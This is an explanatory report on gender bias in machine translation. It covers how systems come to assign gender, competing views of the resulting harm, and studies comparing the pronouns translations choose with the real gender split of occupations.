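# Societal harms of gender bias in machine translation: who is affected and how errors compound

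## How machine translation comes to assign gender, and what counts as harm

Machine translation automatically converts text from a source language into a target language. Languages differ in how much they express about a person's gender, so a translation system often has to write "he" or "she", or a masculine or feminine noun, where the original gave no gender. Systems tend to translate people as men, or as whichever gender a reader would expect for the job, sometimes even when the original was clear. Researchers call this gender bias. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, reviewed 133 papers and found the problem in statistical systems, in the neural networks that replaced them, and in the large language models (such as ChatGPT) that many people now use for translation.

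An earlier survey, *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021), sorts languages into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Turkish, Finnish and Hungarian, have one pronoun for "he" and "she" and no grammatical gender. The second group, which includes English and Danish, has gendered pronouns and a few gendered nouns ("actress"), but words like "friend" and "doctor" can refer to anyone. In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish and Arabic, nouns for people are masculine or feminine, and the words around them must agree. The survey gives the example "He/She is a good friend". The Turkish version, "O iyi bir arkadaş", doesn't mark gender at all, and the English marks it only in the pronoun. The Spanish is either "Él es un buen amigo" or "Ella es una buena amiga", which differ in four words.

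Human and machine translators therefore both have to add information when they translate from Turkish to English or from English to Spanish. Daphne du Maurier never gives the cook's gender in her novel *Rebecca*, so translators working into five languages with grammatical gender had to choose. Some made the cook a man and others a woman.

### Three cases

In *Social biases in machine learning*, Farkas (2020) tested Google Translate with the Hungarian sentence "ő egy orvos", which is word for word "he-or-she a doctor". English has the singular "they", but systems rarely use it. On the bias items of the *Translate With Care* (2025) test set, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a gender-neutral pronoun only 2.5% of the time. In practice the output is "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor".

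In translation from English into Spanish, the difficulty is the gender of the noun. "The doctor" becomes "el doctor" or "la doctora", and the English writer may never have thought about which. Some women doctors call themselves "médico", the masculine noun, so a masculine title does not always mean the translation got the person's gender wrong. *La representación de género en la traducción automática* (Rózsavári, 2026) cites a Facebook poll by a Spanish medical newspaper in which about 65% of the women who answered preferred "médico" to "médica".

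In the remaining case, the source text gives the person's gender, but the system can still get it wrong. In September 2025, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate English sentences into Italian for *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026). It translated a housekeeper called "he" as the feminine "la governante" and a farmer called "she" as the masculine "il contadino". In an older example, a system translated "That nurse is a funny man" into Spanish as "Esa enfermera es un tipo gracioso", which describes a female nurse as a funny guy.

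### How a system arrives at a gender

Developers train a neural translation system on a very large collection of sentences paired with human translations. Google Translate had hundreds of millions of such examples by 2018, according to *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018). Training gradually adjusts the network's internal settings so that it gives higher probability to the words the human translators wrote. To translate a new sentence, the system calculates a probability for every possible next word, given the source sentence and whatever it has already written, then adds a likely word and repeats. In a Spanish translation, for example, "doctora" becomes far more probable than "doctor" once the system has written "la", and no separate step establishes the doctor's gender.

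Large language models can translate, among many other tasks. They learn mostly from ordinary text in many languages, with fewer paired translations, but they still write word by word from learned probabilities.

A translation system that always picks the most probable word can exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training data. Suppose that human translators used a masculine noun for "doctor" in 70 of every 100 training examples and a feminine noun in the other 30. Given a sentence with no clue to the doctor's gender, a well-trained system gives the masculine a probability of about 70% and the feminine about 30%. If it always writes the likelier form, it will write the masculine 100 times out of 100. If it instead drew at random in proportion to the probabilities, it would write the feminine about 30 times. Savoldi and colleagues' 2021 survey cites an experiment in which the usual search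 for the most probable output skewed towards the more frequent, masculine pronouns, while random sampling did not.

Systems can also get gender wrong when the source text makes it clear. *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation* (Ondoño-Soler and Forcada, 2022) describes two ways this happens. First, developers usually take training sentences out of their documents and shuffle them, so the network may lose the earlier sentence that led the human translator to write "doctora". It then learns only that "doctora" appears occasionally. Second, the network may not learn to use a clue even when it is in the same sentence. Both failures can recur when the system translates new text, and each time it falls back on the most frequent form. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada see this as one instance of a general loss of variety, the same kind of problem as a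 system's difficulty in choosing between "copa" and "taza" for "cup".

This account of the mechanism seems right. If so, a language model given a whole document should do better than a system that translates one sentence at a time. But the housekeeper and the farmer each had a pronoun in the same sentence, so more context can't fully solve the problem.

### The masculine default and stereotyped choice

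This process produces two patterns. The first, the masculine default, is a tendency to use masculine forms for people whose gender is ambiguous, whatever their job. It arises because men appear more often in the training text, and because in languages like Spanish the masculine is also the conventional form for mixed groups and people of unknown gender (the "generic masculine", whose effect on readers is a separate dispute). *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) gives both reasons for its finding that every system tested preferred masculine job titles when translating from Basque. The second pattern, stereotyped choice, depends on the particular word. The doctor becomes a man and the nurse a woman because "nurse" often appears near feminine words in the training text.

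In an experiment, Rózsavári typed the Hungarian pronoun "ő" ("he" or "she") plus a job title into Google Translate and asked for Spanish. She grouped 50 jobs and offices as traditionally male or as positions of authority, and all but fashion designer came out masculine. Her list of traditionally female jobs has 24 entries, but five carry the ending "-nő" ("woman") and so aren't ambiguous. Of the other 19, 17 came out feminine, including midwife, cleaner and yoga instructor, while cashier and event organiser came out masculine. She chose the jobs by hand, so the totals shouldn't be read as rates for the language as a whole.

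Her results for verbs are less consistent. Cooking and sewing gave "ella" (she), but sweeping, vacuuming, washing dishes and ironing all gave "él" (he), which no stereotype of housework would predict. Shopping for groceries also gave "él", while browsing around the shops gave "ella". One plausible explanation is that the system defaults to the masculine unless an activity is strongly associated with women. The results in *Translate With Care* fit this explanation. Google Translate wrote "he" in about 75% of the bias items and "she" in about 19%, and across the models tested the ratio of "he" to "she" was two to three times higher in traditionally masculine contexts than in feminine ones.

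The distinction matters for measurement because a system that starts writing "she" for every hairdresser will produce more feminine forms, so it will score better on a simple count even though its translations have become more stereotyped.

### Ambiguity and error

"He is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" are both legitimate translations of "ő egy orvos", so critics object to the pattern over many outputs rather than to any single one. They have to argue for what that pattern should have been, such as an even split or the actual share of women among doctors, because the source text doesn't supply a reference distribution. Writing "la governante" for a man, however, is a mistranslation in the one sentence where it occurs, and readers can identify it without labour statistics.

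Manna and colleagues measured ambiguity and error separately, using a standard set of 3,888 English sentences about people in various jobs. To measure ambiguity, they replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and recorded which gender the Italian translation used, noting that these cases have "no notion of correctness". To measure error, they used pairs of sentences identical except for the pronoun and gave credit only when a model got both right. A model that makes every librarian a woman fails this test, though it would get half marks if each sentence were scored separately.

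| Model | Masculine when the source is ambiguous | Pairs with both genders right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase (Llama 2 with further training on translation data) | 85.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct (TowerBase after training to follow translation instructions) | 75.2% | 36.7% |

Llama 2's ordinary accuracy was 48.9%, which means many of its correct answers did not depend on the pronoun. These are small open models, well behind current commercial assistants, so the figures are better evidence of how the errors arise than of how common they are today.

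A cue can also partly influence a translation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) examined the range of outputs from OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models, for a mechanic who was clearly a woman. The models produced both masculine and feminine nouns in Spanish, French and Ukrainian, but only masculine ones in Russian.

Whether a translation has made a gender error or resolved an ambiguity depends on how much of the text one considers. "The doctor arrived late" is ambiguous on its own, but not if the previous sentence shows that the doctor is a woman. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review, 118 studied translation one sentence at a time, which makes some errors look like ambiguity.

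### From a translated interview to paired outputs

In the best-known example, Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University, gave interviews to Spanish newspapers in Madrid and later ran the text through Google Translate. Schiebinger (2014) wrote in *Nature*, "I was referred to repeatedly as 'he'". In Mètode's *Interview with Londa Schiebinger*, she said that the output also had an occasional "it wrote". Spanish speakers usually leave out the subject pronoun, so "dijo" can mean "he said" or "she said". Many of the sentences were probably ambiguous on their own, but the article mentioned several times that she was a woman.

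Schiebinger's explanation was that "he" is more common than "she" on the web. In American English books, the ratio had fallen from a peak of four to one in the 1960s to about two to one, but a system that chooses the more common form writes "he" at either ratio. In the summer of 2012, she presented the problem to Google staff and other language-processing experts at a workshop at Harvard. She recalled that they listened for about 20 minutes and said, "We can fix that!" But according to a summary of her case study in *Machine Translation*, balancing the pronouns in the training text would only lead systems to misgender men and women at random (refer to them with words of the wrong gender). A system would instead have to work out the gender of each person in the text.

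Public attention came later, mostly through Turkish. In 2017 Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* pointed out that Google Translate turned "o bir doktor" into "he is a doctor" and the equivalent sentence about a nurse into "she is a nurse". That November the writer Alex Shams posted similar outputs on Twitter, including "he is hard working" and "she is lazy"; the AI Incident Database has a press report about his posts. The news site Quartz arranged similar outputs as a poem. Readers noticed the stereotypes, but the poem also includes "he is a secretary", "he is a florist" and "he is a belly dancer", which come from the masculine default.

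In December 2018, Google responded by showing both a feminine and a masculine translation on its website. It did this for single words translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and for phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English. Johnson (2018) described the Turkish system in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*. One model detected whether a query was gender-neutral, as Google estimated about 10% of Turkish queries were. The translation model then produced a version for each gender, and a final step checked whether the two differed only in gender. If they differed in any other way, the user saw a single default translation, so coverage was partial even for Turkish.

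Other languages were not fixed right away. In 2021 Dora Vargha, a lecturer at the University of Exeter, ran the same sort of test in Hungarian and posted the skewed results, as Comic Sands' *Humanities Scholar Uses Google Translate* (2021) reported. In February 2025 Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues entered the Finnish for "he/she is a doctor, he/she is a nurse" into Google Translate and its competitor DeepL. Both gave "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

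### What counts as harm

Skewed output is not always harmful. In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues call a system biased when it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. Whether the discrimination is unfair is a moral judgement, which counting pronouns cannot settle. To describe who is harmed and how, they borrow two categories from the AI scholar Kate Crawford.

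Representational harm is harm done by the way a group is portrayed. The survey divides it into under-representation and stereotyping. Under-representation makes a group less visible, as when most of the women in a text become men in translation, or when a system has no forms for non-binary people. Stereotyping attaches a group to a limited or belittling role, and it can occur even when the translated gender is correct. In an Italian example from the 2025 review, "È un professore" becomes "He is a professor", while "È una professoressa" becomes "She is a teacher", which is a lower rank.

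Allocational harm occurs when a group is given fewer resources or opportunities. One example would be a job advertisement that was translated in the masculine and drew fewer women applicants as a result. The survey's own example is the translation system itself, a resource that is less useful to some users because it works less well for them. Because of this quality-of-service gap, a woman who translates her own biography has to find and correct the masculine forms, while a man with the same biography doesn't.

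Researchers disagree about where representational harm ends and allocational harm begins. Manna and colleagues count the under-representation of women in male-dominated professions as allocational, but under the 2021 survey's definition it would be representational until someone loses time, money or an opportunity. The stricter usage is more useful because the two claims need different evidence. Reading the output is enough to show that a translation leaves women out, but showing that they lose something as a result requires observing people.

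The categories also do not match the distinction between ambiguity and error. "He is a doctor" is a correct translation of a gender-neutral sentence in a Hungarian grammar exercise. If the sentence comes from a letter about a real woman, the same translation misgenders her, even though the translator, human or machine, had no way to know.

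## Four views of how much harm is done

Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a translation system refers to a woman doctor as "he". On the intrinsic view, the mistranslation wrongs her even if it has no further consequences. On the measured-loss view, a claim of harm needs evidence that she or someone else lost something by it. On the scale view, one such sentence hardly matters, and the harm comes from repeating the same choice across millions of texts. On the sceptical view, the system made a reasonable guess, and nobody has shown that such guesses damage society.

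The same person's work can support more than one of the four views. Beatrice Savoldi, who studies translation technology at Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy, is the first author of papers that support three of them. No prominent researcher seems to have argued the whole sceptical case about machine translation. Each of its supporters holds one part of it, often while rejecting the rest.

### The intrinsic view: misrepresentation is a wrong in itself

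Discussions of harm usually start from a 2017 keynote by Kate Crawford, which gave the field its two categories, allocational and representational harm. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes her as saying that representational harm occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", and that it can occur "regardless of whether resources are being withheld". One of her examples was Latanya Sweeney's finding that Google searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who saw such an advertisement might reject the applicant, which would be an allocational harm. Crawford argued that the association with crime is harmful even if no employer sees the advertisement.

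The technology site Packt Hub's notes on the talk list Google Translate's choice of pronouns when translating from Turkish among the speaker's examples of stereotyping. According to the notes, harms of allocation happen at a definite moment and are easy to quantify, while harms of representation affect attitudes over a long time and are hard to track. If that is right, a lack of measured losses is only weak evidence that a translation did no harm.

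Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Language (Technology) is Power* that researchers should treat representational harms as "harmful in their own right", because language helps to keep social hierarchies in place. The words for a group mark who belongs to it and how it ranks, and the stereotypes people pass on through language help to justify treating the group badly. On this view, a translation that makes the professor a man and the schoolteacher a woman is harmful because it repeats a ranking of men above women, even if no one can trace a lost job to it.

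This argument still depends partly on consequences. If wording had no influence on how people rank men and women, the objection to the professor and the schoolteacher would be much weaker. Blodgett and colleagues come close to saying so when they describe the hope that gender-fair language will give men and women more equal standing.

A more personal version of the view avoids the difficulty, because a woman described in the masculine has a complaint much like that of someone called by the wrong name, and she doesn't need to show that it affected her career. In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues give the example of women and non-binary scientists who appear under masculine job titles on automatically translated web pages. They warn that these people may feel the translation denies who they are, and cite research that links stereotyping with lower self-esteem.

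In both versions, the view depends on readers taking the masculine form to mean a man. If they take it to cover everyone, the text hasn't misrepresented anybody. The view also assumes that a text can wrong people without leaving them worse off in any way they could name. Most people would probably accept this about an official letter that calls a woman "he" throughout, but it is harder to accept about a sentence in a grammar exercise, which describes no one in particular. Even someone who fully accepts it will struggle to say how much harm is done, because there is no obvious unit for comparing one misgendered doctor with a hundred stereotyped nurses.

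### The measured-loss view: harm should show up in what people lose

Blodgett and colleagues also made much of the case for measuring harm. They read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 23 gave vague reasons for caring about it, or none. One paper warned of "scaling up social injustice" without explaining which injustice or how. About a third of the papers expressed no moral concern and often discussed only performance problems, including one on translation that objected to "translations with identifiable errors". Thirty papers mentioned allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Others (16%) named a stereotype together with some later loss, usually in sorting job applications, but many of these never measured the loss. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

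Only eight of those papers were about machine translation. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar complaint about translation research. It argues that researchers had implied that bias harms people, or inferred harm from automatic scores, without checking whether a worse score meant a worse outcome for anybody.

Savoldi and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, in April 2024 to see how often researchers had involved people. Of the 251 articles the search returned, 105 were relevant, and only 24 of those involved people in assessing bias. In 18 of the 24, the people were evaluators, often expert linguists, who judged a system's output. The other six consulted people whom bias might affect, five through surveys and one through a participatory project in which a community helped to lead the research. The five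 surveys all dealt with non-binary language, such as how to translate the pronouns "ze" and "xe". As far as Savoldi and colleagues knew, nobody had measured whether women get a worse service than men.

The 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues repeated the exercise with a search in December 2024.

| | April 2024 search | December 2024 search |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers | 105 | 133 |
| People evaluate the output | 18 | 27 |
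| Surveys of people who may be affected | 5 | 12 |
| Participatory projects | 1 | 1 |

The share of papers that consulted affected people rose from about 6% to about 10%, though the two searches used different keywords, so some of the rise may not be real. The later review found that 50 of the 108 papers explicitly about gender bias treated it as a purely technical or linguistic problem and did not discuss harm to disadvantaged groups. Both reviews drew almost entirely on the ACL Anthology, so they would miss work that sociologists or translation scholars published elsewhere.

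This view is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A loss measured in minutes or euros can be compared with the cost of a fix and attributed to the people who bear it, which makes it more useful to a developer than a count of pronouns. In a 2024 experiment, Savoldi and colleagues found that correcting output into the feminine took about twice as long on average as correcting it into the masculine.

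But the gap in the research doesn't show that the harm is small. Savoldi and colleagues contrast it with a 2021 qualitative survey that singled out machine translation as an application with a high risk of harm from gender bias, well before anyone tried to measure that harm.

Researchers may also measure the wrong thing. Blodgett and colleagues warn against "measuring or mitigating only what is convenient to measure", and editing time is convenient to measure. It is much harder to study whether a girl who reads about male engineers for ten years loses interest in engineering. Under a strict rule of "no measured loss, no harm", her loss would not count because it is hard to measure. Savoldi and colleagues seem to hold a milder version, which requires only that claims about losses be supported by evidence of losses. This is hard to dispute, and someone who holds the intrinsic view can accept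 it too.

### The scale view: small errors become large ones

Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, accept that a single translation of an ambiguous job title is not necessarily biased. They see the problem in systematic patterns, which they describe as "reflecting and perpetuating societal stereotypes". *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) extends the argument to clear errors, such as translating a male housekeeper as the feminine "la governante". It argues that if systems make such errors systematically and on a large scale, they can cause both representational and allocational harm, which falls disproportionately on marginalised groups.

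Repetition could increase the harm from small errors. The human translators of *Rebecca* disagreed about whether the cook was a man or a woman, but a translation system with millions of users tends to make the same choice every time. In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues predict that in the long run this repetition will reinforce prejudices, such as the belief that only men are qualified for senior positions.

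The harms could also grow when people reuse mistranslated text. Websites now embed machine translation, and Savoldi and colleagues point out that readers may not notice mistakes in fluent text. They may then copy a wrongly gendered title into an article or a staff list. Some researchers also suspect that translated text ends up in training data and strengthens the bias in later systems.

However, the scale view holds only if each error has some small effect on somebody and those effects keep adding up. They might level off instead. A person who has read about male engineers all her life may not change her beliefs at all after reading about one more. The output also has to reach people, and much machine translation probably has a single reader who only wants the gist of an email.

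The published claims are mostly about what could happen. Savoldi and colleagues write that harms "can aggregate", which is a reasonable prediction, but they don't estimate how many people read the output or how much it changes them. Scale also makes repair easier, because when Google fixes a language pair, every user gets the fix, which no style guide for human translators could achieve.

### The sceptical view: grammar, ambiguity and real job statistics

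Many of the translations that people call biased come from ambiguous source sentences. Slator's *Bias in Machine Translation* describes the doctor's gender in "I am your new doctor" as "an unresolvable ambiguity". Měchura's *A Taxonomy of Bias-Causing Ambiguities in Machine Translation* treats gender as one of several such ambiguities. The English "you" doesn't show whether the speaker is addressing one person or several, or how formally, and many languages force the translator to decide. A system that must choose without this information will sometimes be wrong, however well built it is.

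Neither source is sceptical about bias, though. Slator calls stereotyped guesses biased, and Měchura's taxonomy is part of a tool for detecting and correcting them. Ambiguity excuses a stereotyped guess in one sentence, but sceptics still have to explain why guesses across many sentences follow stereotypes.

One view is that the pattern is accurate. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, note that some researchers treat an equal number of "he" and "she" as the standard. Most occupations don't have an equal number of men and women, so Farkas and Németh argue that a system that departs from 50:50 isn't necessarily biased and may only be reflecting society. They count a departure as bias only if it amplifies existing occupational segregation. By this standard, they still found bias against both genders, but much more often against women.

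A translator can guess gender correctly as often as possible and still give a false picture of a profession. Farkas and Németh's ideal translator writes "she" for any job in which most workers are women, and "he" where most are men. If 60% of a country's pharmacists are women, it writes "she" for every pharmacist, which is the best guess for each sentence taken alone. But someone who read a thousand of these translations would conclude that men never become pharmacists.

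Crawford objects to using the job statistics at all. "Do we assume neutral is what we have in the world today?" she asked in her keynote, as Gizmodo reports. If few women hold a job because of discrimination, a system that matches the statistics passes on the results of that discrimination. This is a moral disagreement about which distribution to use as the reference, so better statistics wouldn't resolve it.

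Sceptics can add that in languages with grammatical gender, a masculine noun need not refer to a man. In *Zeugen gesucht!*, Trutkowski and Weiß use evidence from grammar to defend the generic masculine in German. German speakers can say "Hans ist Pilot. Maria auch" (Hans is a pilot, and so is Maria) because the masculine "Pilot" can also apply to Maria. But "Maria ist Pilotin. Hans auch" is ungrammatical, since the feminine noun can't apply to Hans.

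Trutkowski and Weiß also found generic uses, as far back as Old High German, of words for roles that women have always had, such as guest, neighbour and sinner. This is evidence against the common belief that the generic reading appeared only once women entered men's professions. They also argue that what readers associate with masculine nouns in experiments is not part of what the nouns mean. In one well-known study, German speakers, whose word for "bridge" is feminine, called bridges beautiful and slender, while Spanish speakers, whose word is masculine, called them strong and dangerous, but none of those adjectives is part of the meaning of "bridge".

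Some institutions support this position. In 2012 the Spanish linguist Ignacio Bosque wrote a report for the Royal Spanish Academy, *Sexismo lingüístico y visibilidad de la mujer*, which 25 academy members signed. Bosque complained that universities, unions and town councils had produced guides to non-sexist language mostly without linguists, and he preferred the generic masculine to the guides' alternatives. He accepted that Spanish women face discrimination, for example in pay. Germany's Federal Court of Justice later ruled that people have no legal right to have forms use nouns that match their gender, reasoning that in ordinary usage a masculine noun can refer to anyone.

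*Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch* (Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues, 2025) names Eisenberg, Meineke and Zifonun among the other linguists who consider the generic masculine neutral. Against this view, it cites many experiments in which people connected these nouns with men more quickly and easily than with women. Zifonun replied that a typical generic masculine is indefinite, as in a remark about foreigners in Germany, whereas a leading experiment had used definite phrases like "the spies". A later experiment included words like "all" and still found the male bias.

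Müller-Spitzer and colleagues also annotated 6,195 uses of 21 nouns in the German press to see what is typical. Zifonun was largely right that generic masculines occur in indefinite phrases, but they were also mostly plural, which limits how far the defence of generic masculines applies to machine translation. The defence suits a plural like "los médicos" for a group of doctors, but it suits a noun for a particular woman much less well. Trutkowski and Weiß themselves mark "Anna ist ein netter Lehrer" (Anna is a nice teacher, with a masculine noun) as less acceptable than the feminine version. An argument about German or Spanish nouns also doesn't justify using "he" in an English translation from Hungarian.

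Sceptics can also question the tests. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the first test set for gender bias in translation, and found that all six systems tested were prone to biased errors in all eight target languages. Manna and colleagues used WinoMT for their Italian experiment. Its sentences come from two older sets, Winogender and WinoBias, which test whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to. A typical sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation".

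Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined Winogender, WinoBias and two test sets for language models. They read all 120 Winogender templates and samples of 100 items from the other sets, looking for faults that ranged from spelling mistakes to supposed stereotypes that nobody holds. They found no faults in 58% of the Winogender items, 38% and 22% of the items in the two parts of WinoBias, and at most 6% of the items in the language-model sets.

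An ambiguous pronoun can change the result of a translation test. One WinoBias sentence reads "The supervisor berated the accountant for failure to adhere to her protocol". The answer key assigns "her" to the accountant, but the protocol could easily be the supervisor's, in which case nothing in the sentence gives the accountant's gender. A system with a masculine default will then write a male accountant whichever pronoun appears, and a translation test with this key would mark it right for "his" and wrong for "her". The wrong mark would suggest that the system had misread the pronoun, when it had only applied its default. In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues note that WinoMT's sentence structures are open to more than one interpretation.

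This only partly supports the sceptics. Blodgett and colleagues criticise how researchers measure stereotyping, not the concern behind it, and they didn't examine any translation test sets. Of the 11 popular translation sets in the 2025 review, five use artificial template sentences, five use natural text from sources such as Wikipedia and TED talks, and one mixes the two. The criticism of templates doesn't apply to the natural sets. Artificial sentences are also a poor guide to real use, so they could understate the problem as well as overstate it.

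The last part of the sceptical case, that effects on society are unproven, relies on the same literature reviews as the measured-loss view. If so few studies involve the people affected, the claim that translations entrench prejudice is a prediction. To conclude that the harm is small, a sceptic must also assume that an effect nobody has shown is probably small. That would be reasonable if many people had looked and found nothing, but few have looked. Overall, the sceptical arguments are much stronger for ambiguous sentences than for errors, and none of them justifies using "la governante" for a man when the sentence clearly calls him "he".

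### Questions that evidence could answer

The disagreement is partly factual and partly moral. No measurement will settle the moral question of whether a text can wrong a woman if she loses nothing by it and it changes nobody's mind.

- Do systems show a more lopsided gender split than the occupations themselves? If the two match, the sceptics are right that much of the supposed bias is accurate. If systems exaggerate the split, sceptics lose the argument by Farkas and Németh's standard as well as by the 50:50 one, and the scale view gains, because the pattern misleads readers.
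- Do the errors persist in natural text with a clear cue to the person's gender? If they do, faulty templates can't explain them, which helps all three of the other views. If they mostly disappear, the sceptics gain.
- Does a woman spend more time or money than a man to get an equally good translation? A consistent difference would support the measured-loss view, because it is a loss with an identifiable payer. No difference would help the sceptics.
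- Do people object when a system misgenders them, even if it has no practical result? Strong objections would support the intrinsic view, especially if people still object after learning that the source was ambiguous. If most people treat it like a typing error, the measured-loss and sceptical views look better.
- Do readers picture a man when they see a masculine job title? If they do, the intrinsic view has its factual premise, and the scale view has a way for small effects to begin. If they picture men and women equally, the defenders of the generic masculine are right about the part that matters for harm.
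- Do gendered job titles change who applies for a job or who gets it? A clear effect would give the measured-loss view its most serious loss, and the scale view a reason to worry about translated job advertisements. A well-run study that found no effect would be better evidence for the sceptics than the present lack of studies.
- Do errors survive as text passes through further translations, readers and systems, or do people catch them? Survival and growth would support the scale view. If people usually correct them early, small errors stay small, and the case for serious harm rests on what each error does to the person it describes.

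## Do translations copy the gender split of occupations or exaggerate it?

Translations exaggerate the gender split. Four tests published between 2018 and 2026 compared translations with employment figures, and in all four the systems used "he" or a masculine noun more often than men's share of those jobs would justify. Any system that gives only one answer will exaggerate to some extent, and a few of the most alarming scores depend heavily on the formula used to calculate them, but a large masculine skew remains after accounting for both.

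### What accurate statistics would produce

A system that always picks the likelier pronoun exaggerates the gender split even if its employment figures are perfect, because it uses "she" every time for a job that is 60% female. Farkas and Németh call such a system deterministic, and they tested one, Google Translate. A probabilistic translator would choose at random, using "she" about 60% of the time and "he" about 40%.

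Exaggeration of this kind can leave the overall split between men and women unchanged. A hypothetical country might have only two jobs, equally common, with women making up 60% of pharmacists and men 60% of bakers. A system that always chose the likelier pronoun would write "she" for every pharmacist and "he" for every baker. Half of its pronouns would be feminine, matching the workforce, but its translations would contain no male pharmacists or female bakers. If 60% of the pharmacists were men too, every pronoun would be masculine.

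Farkas and Németh designed their measure so that it doesn't blame a system for this unavoidable error. They give a translation one error point for every percent of workers whom the pronoun doesn't fit. If Et is the error of the system under test and Eo is the smallest error that any single pronoun could have, then the bias is

B = (Et − Eo) / Eo

In the job that is 60% female, "she" doesn't fit the 40% who are men, so Eo is 40. A system that writes "he" leaves out the 60% who are women, so Et is 60 and B is (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5, or 50% more error than necessary. A system that writes "she" gets a B of 0, although it never mentions a man who does the job. This standard is generous because it doesn't penalize a system for always choosing the majority gender, so that choice can't explain a high B.

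### Hungarian jobs in Google Translate

In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) made an early comparison between translations and employment figures. They put 1,019 American job titles into simple sentences in 12 languages and translated them into English with Google Translate. Only 11.8% of the translations had a feminine pronoun, while women made up 35.9% of workers in the average job on the list.

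The results behind that average varied widely between languages. Most Basque sentences were translated with a neutral pronoun or with none that the researchers could identify, and only 0.4% had a feminine one. For Hungarian and Finnish the figure was about 34%, close to women's share of the jobs. But as with the pharmacists and bakers, a total can match when individual jobs don't. Farkas and Németh also objected that comparing translations directly with employment shares is unfair, because a deterministic system can't reproduce those shares.

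Farkas and Németh ran their own test in April 2020 with 742 Hungarian job titles, each in the sentence "ő egy..." ("he or she is a..."). They used Google's document translation, which gave one pronoun per sentence. While they were preparing the paper, Google began to show both pronouns for Hungarian, but only when a user entered a single sentence.

Measured against the Hungarian census, Google Translate chose a pronoun that didn't match the majority of workers for 35% of the jobs. It wrote "he" for 67% of the jobs that mostly women do, and "she" for only 14% of the jobs that mostly men do. These figures imply that about 40% of the jobs were mostly female, so a program that always wrote "he" would have been wrong for about 40% of them, only slightly more than Google Translate. Measured against American employment figures, Google Translate was wrong for 44% of job categories, and the program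 that always wrote "he" would have been wrong for about 43%.

Many of the errors were large. Among the jobs with the wrong pronoun, the median B was 1.01, equivalent to a job where two-thirds of the workers are the gender the translation left out. For example, about 73% of Hungarian statisticians are women, but the translation used "he", which gives a B of 1.7. Dancers and choreographers share a census category that is 58% female, and Google Translate wrote "she" for the dancer and "he" for the choreographer.

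The building industry had the highest average score of any sector, and the bias was against men. The score is probably so high because almost no women work in some building trades, so a single "she" produces a very large B.

Farkas and Németh also tested whether the translations were closer to what people believe about jobs than to who does them. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Hungarian adults about 100 of the jobs, with 200 people rating each job on a scale from very masculine to very feminine. Google's pronoun differed from the survey result for 20 jobs and from the census for 30. Only 20% of respondents said they based their ratings on the numbers of men and women in a job, while 47% said they based them on the physical abilities it requires.

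The exact percentages depend on the wording, because leaving out "egy" ("a") or starting the sentence with a capital letter could change the pronoun in the translation. But such details are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 67% against 14%.

### Greek and French

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025, from English into Greek and French. Their measure, GRAPE (short for Gender Ratio Probabilities), compares how often a system writes a gender with how often a reference distribution says it should:

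GRAPE = (observed share − reference share) / reference share

GRAPE scores masculine and feminine forms separately. A masculine score of 0 means the system matches the reference, 1 means it writes masculine forms twice as often as expected, and −1 means it never writes them. The reference can be an even gender split or the actual split in employment, and which of these a system should aim for is a separate dispute. Unlike B, GRAPE doesn't adjust for the rounding that a deterministic system can't avoid.

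The test needed English texts about people in every kind of job, with no clue to anyone's gender. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues first searched more than 250,000 real texts, but these covered only 43 of the 436 occupations in the standard international classification. So they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write short stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations. Experts in gender studies and sociology removed the faulty texts, leaving 9,805 in the final dataset, called GAMBIT.

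Claude labelled the gender of each noun in the translations, although it was also one of the six systems tested. Labelling is much easier than translating, and Claude labelled over 98% of nouns correctly in texts where the answer was known. Its labels also didn't favour its own translations.

| System | French: masculine forms | French: GRAPE against employment | Greek: masculine forms | Greek: GRAPE against employment |
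|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 (open translation model) | 97.0% | 0.90 | 97.5% | 0.71 |
| Google Translate | 96.0% | 0.89 | 98.5% | 0.72 |
| NLLB, small version (open translation model) | 96.0% | 0.88 | 95.5% | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.5% | 0.83 | 96.0% | 0.67 |
| EuroLLM (small language model) | 93.0% | 0.82 | 89.0% | 0.56 |
| NLLB, larger version | 83.0% | 0.63 | 79.0% | 0.38 |

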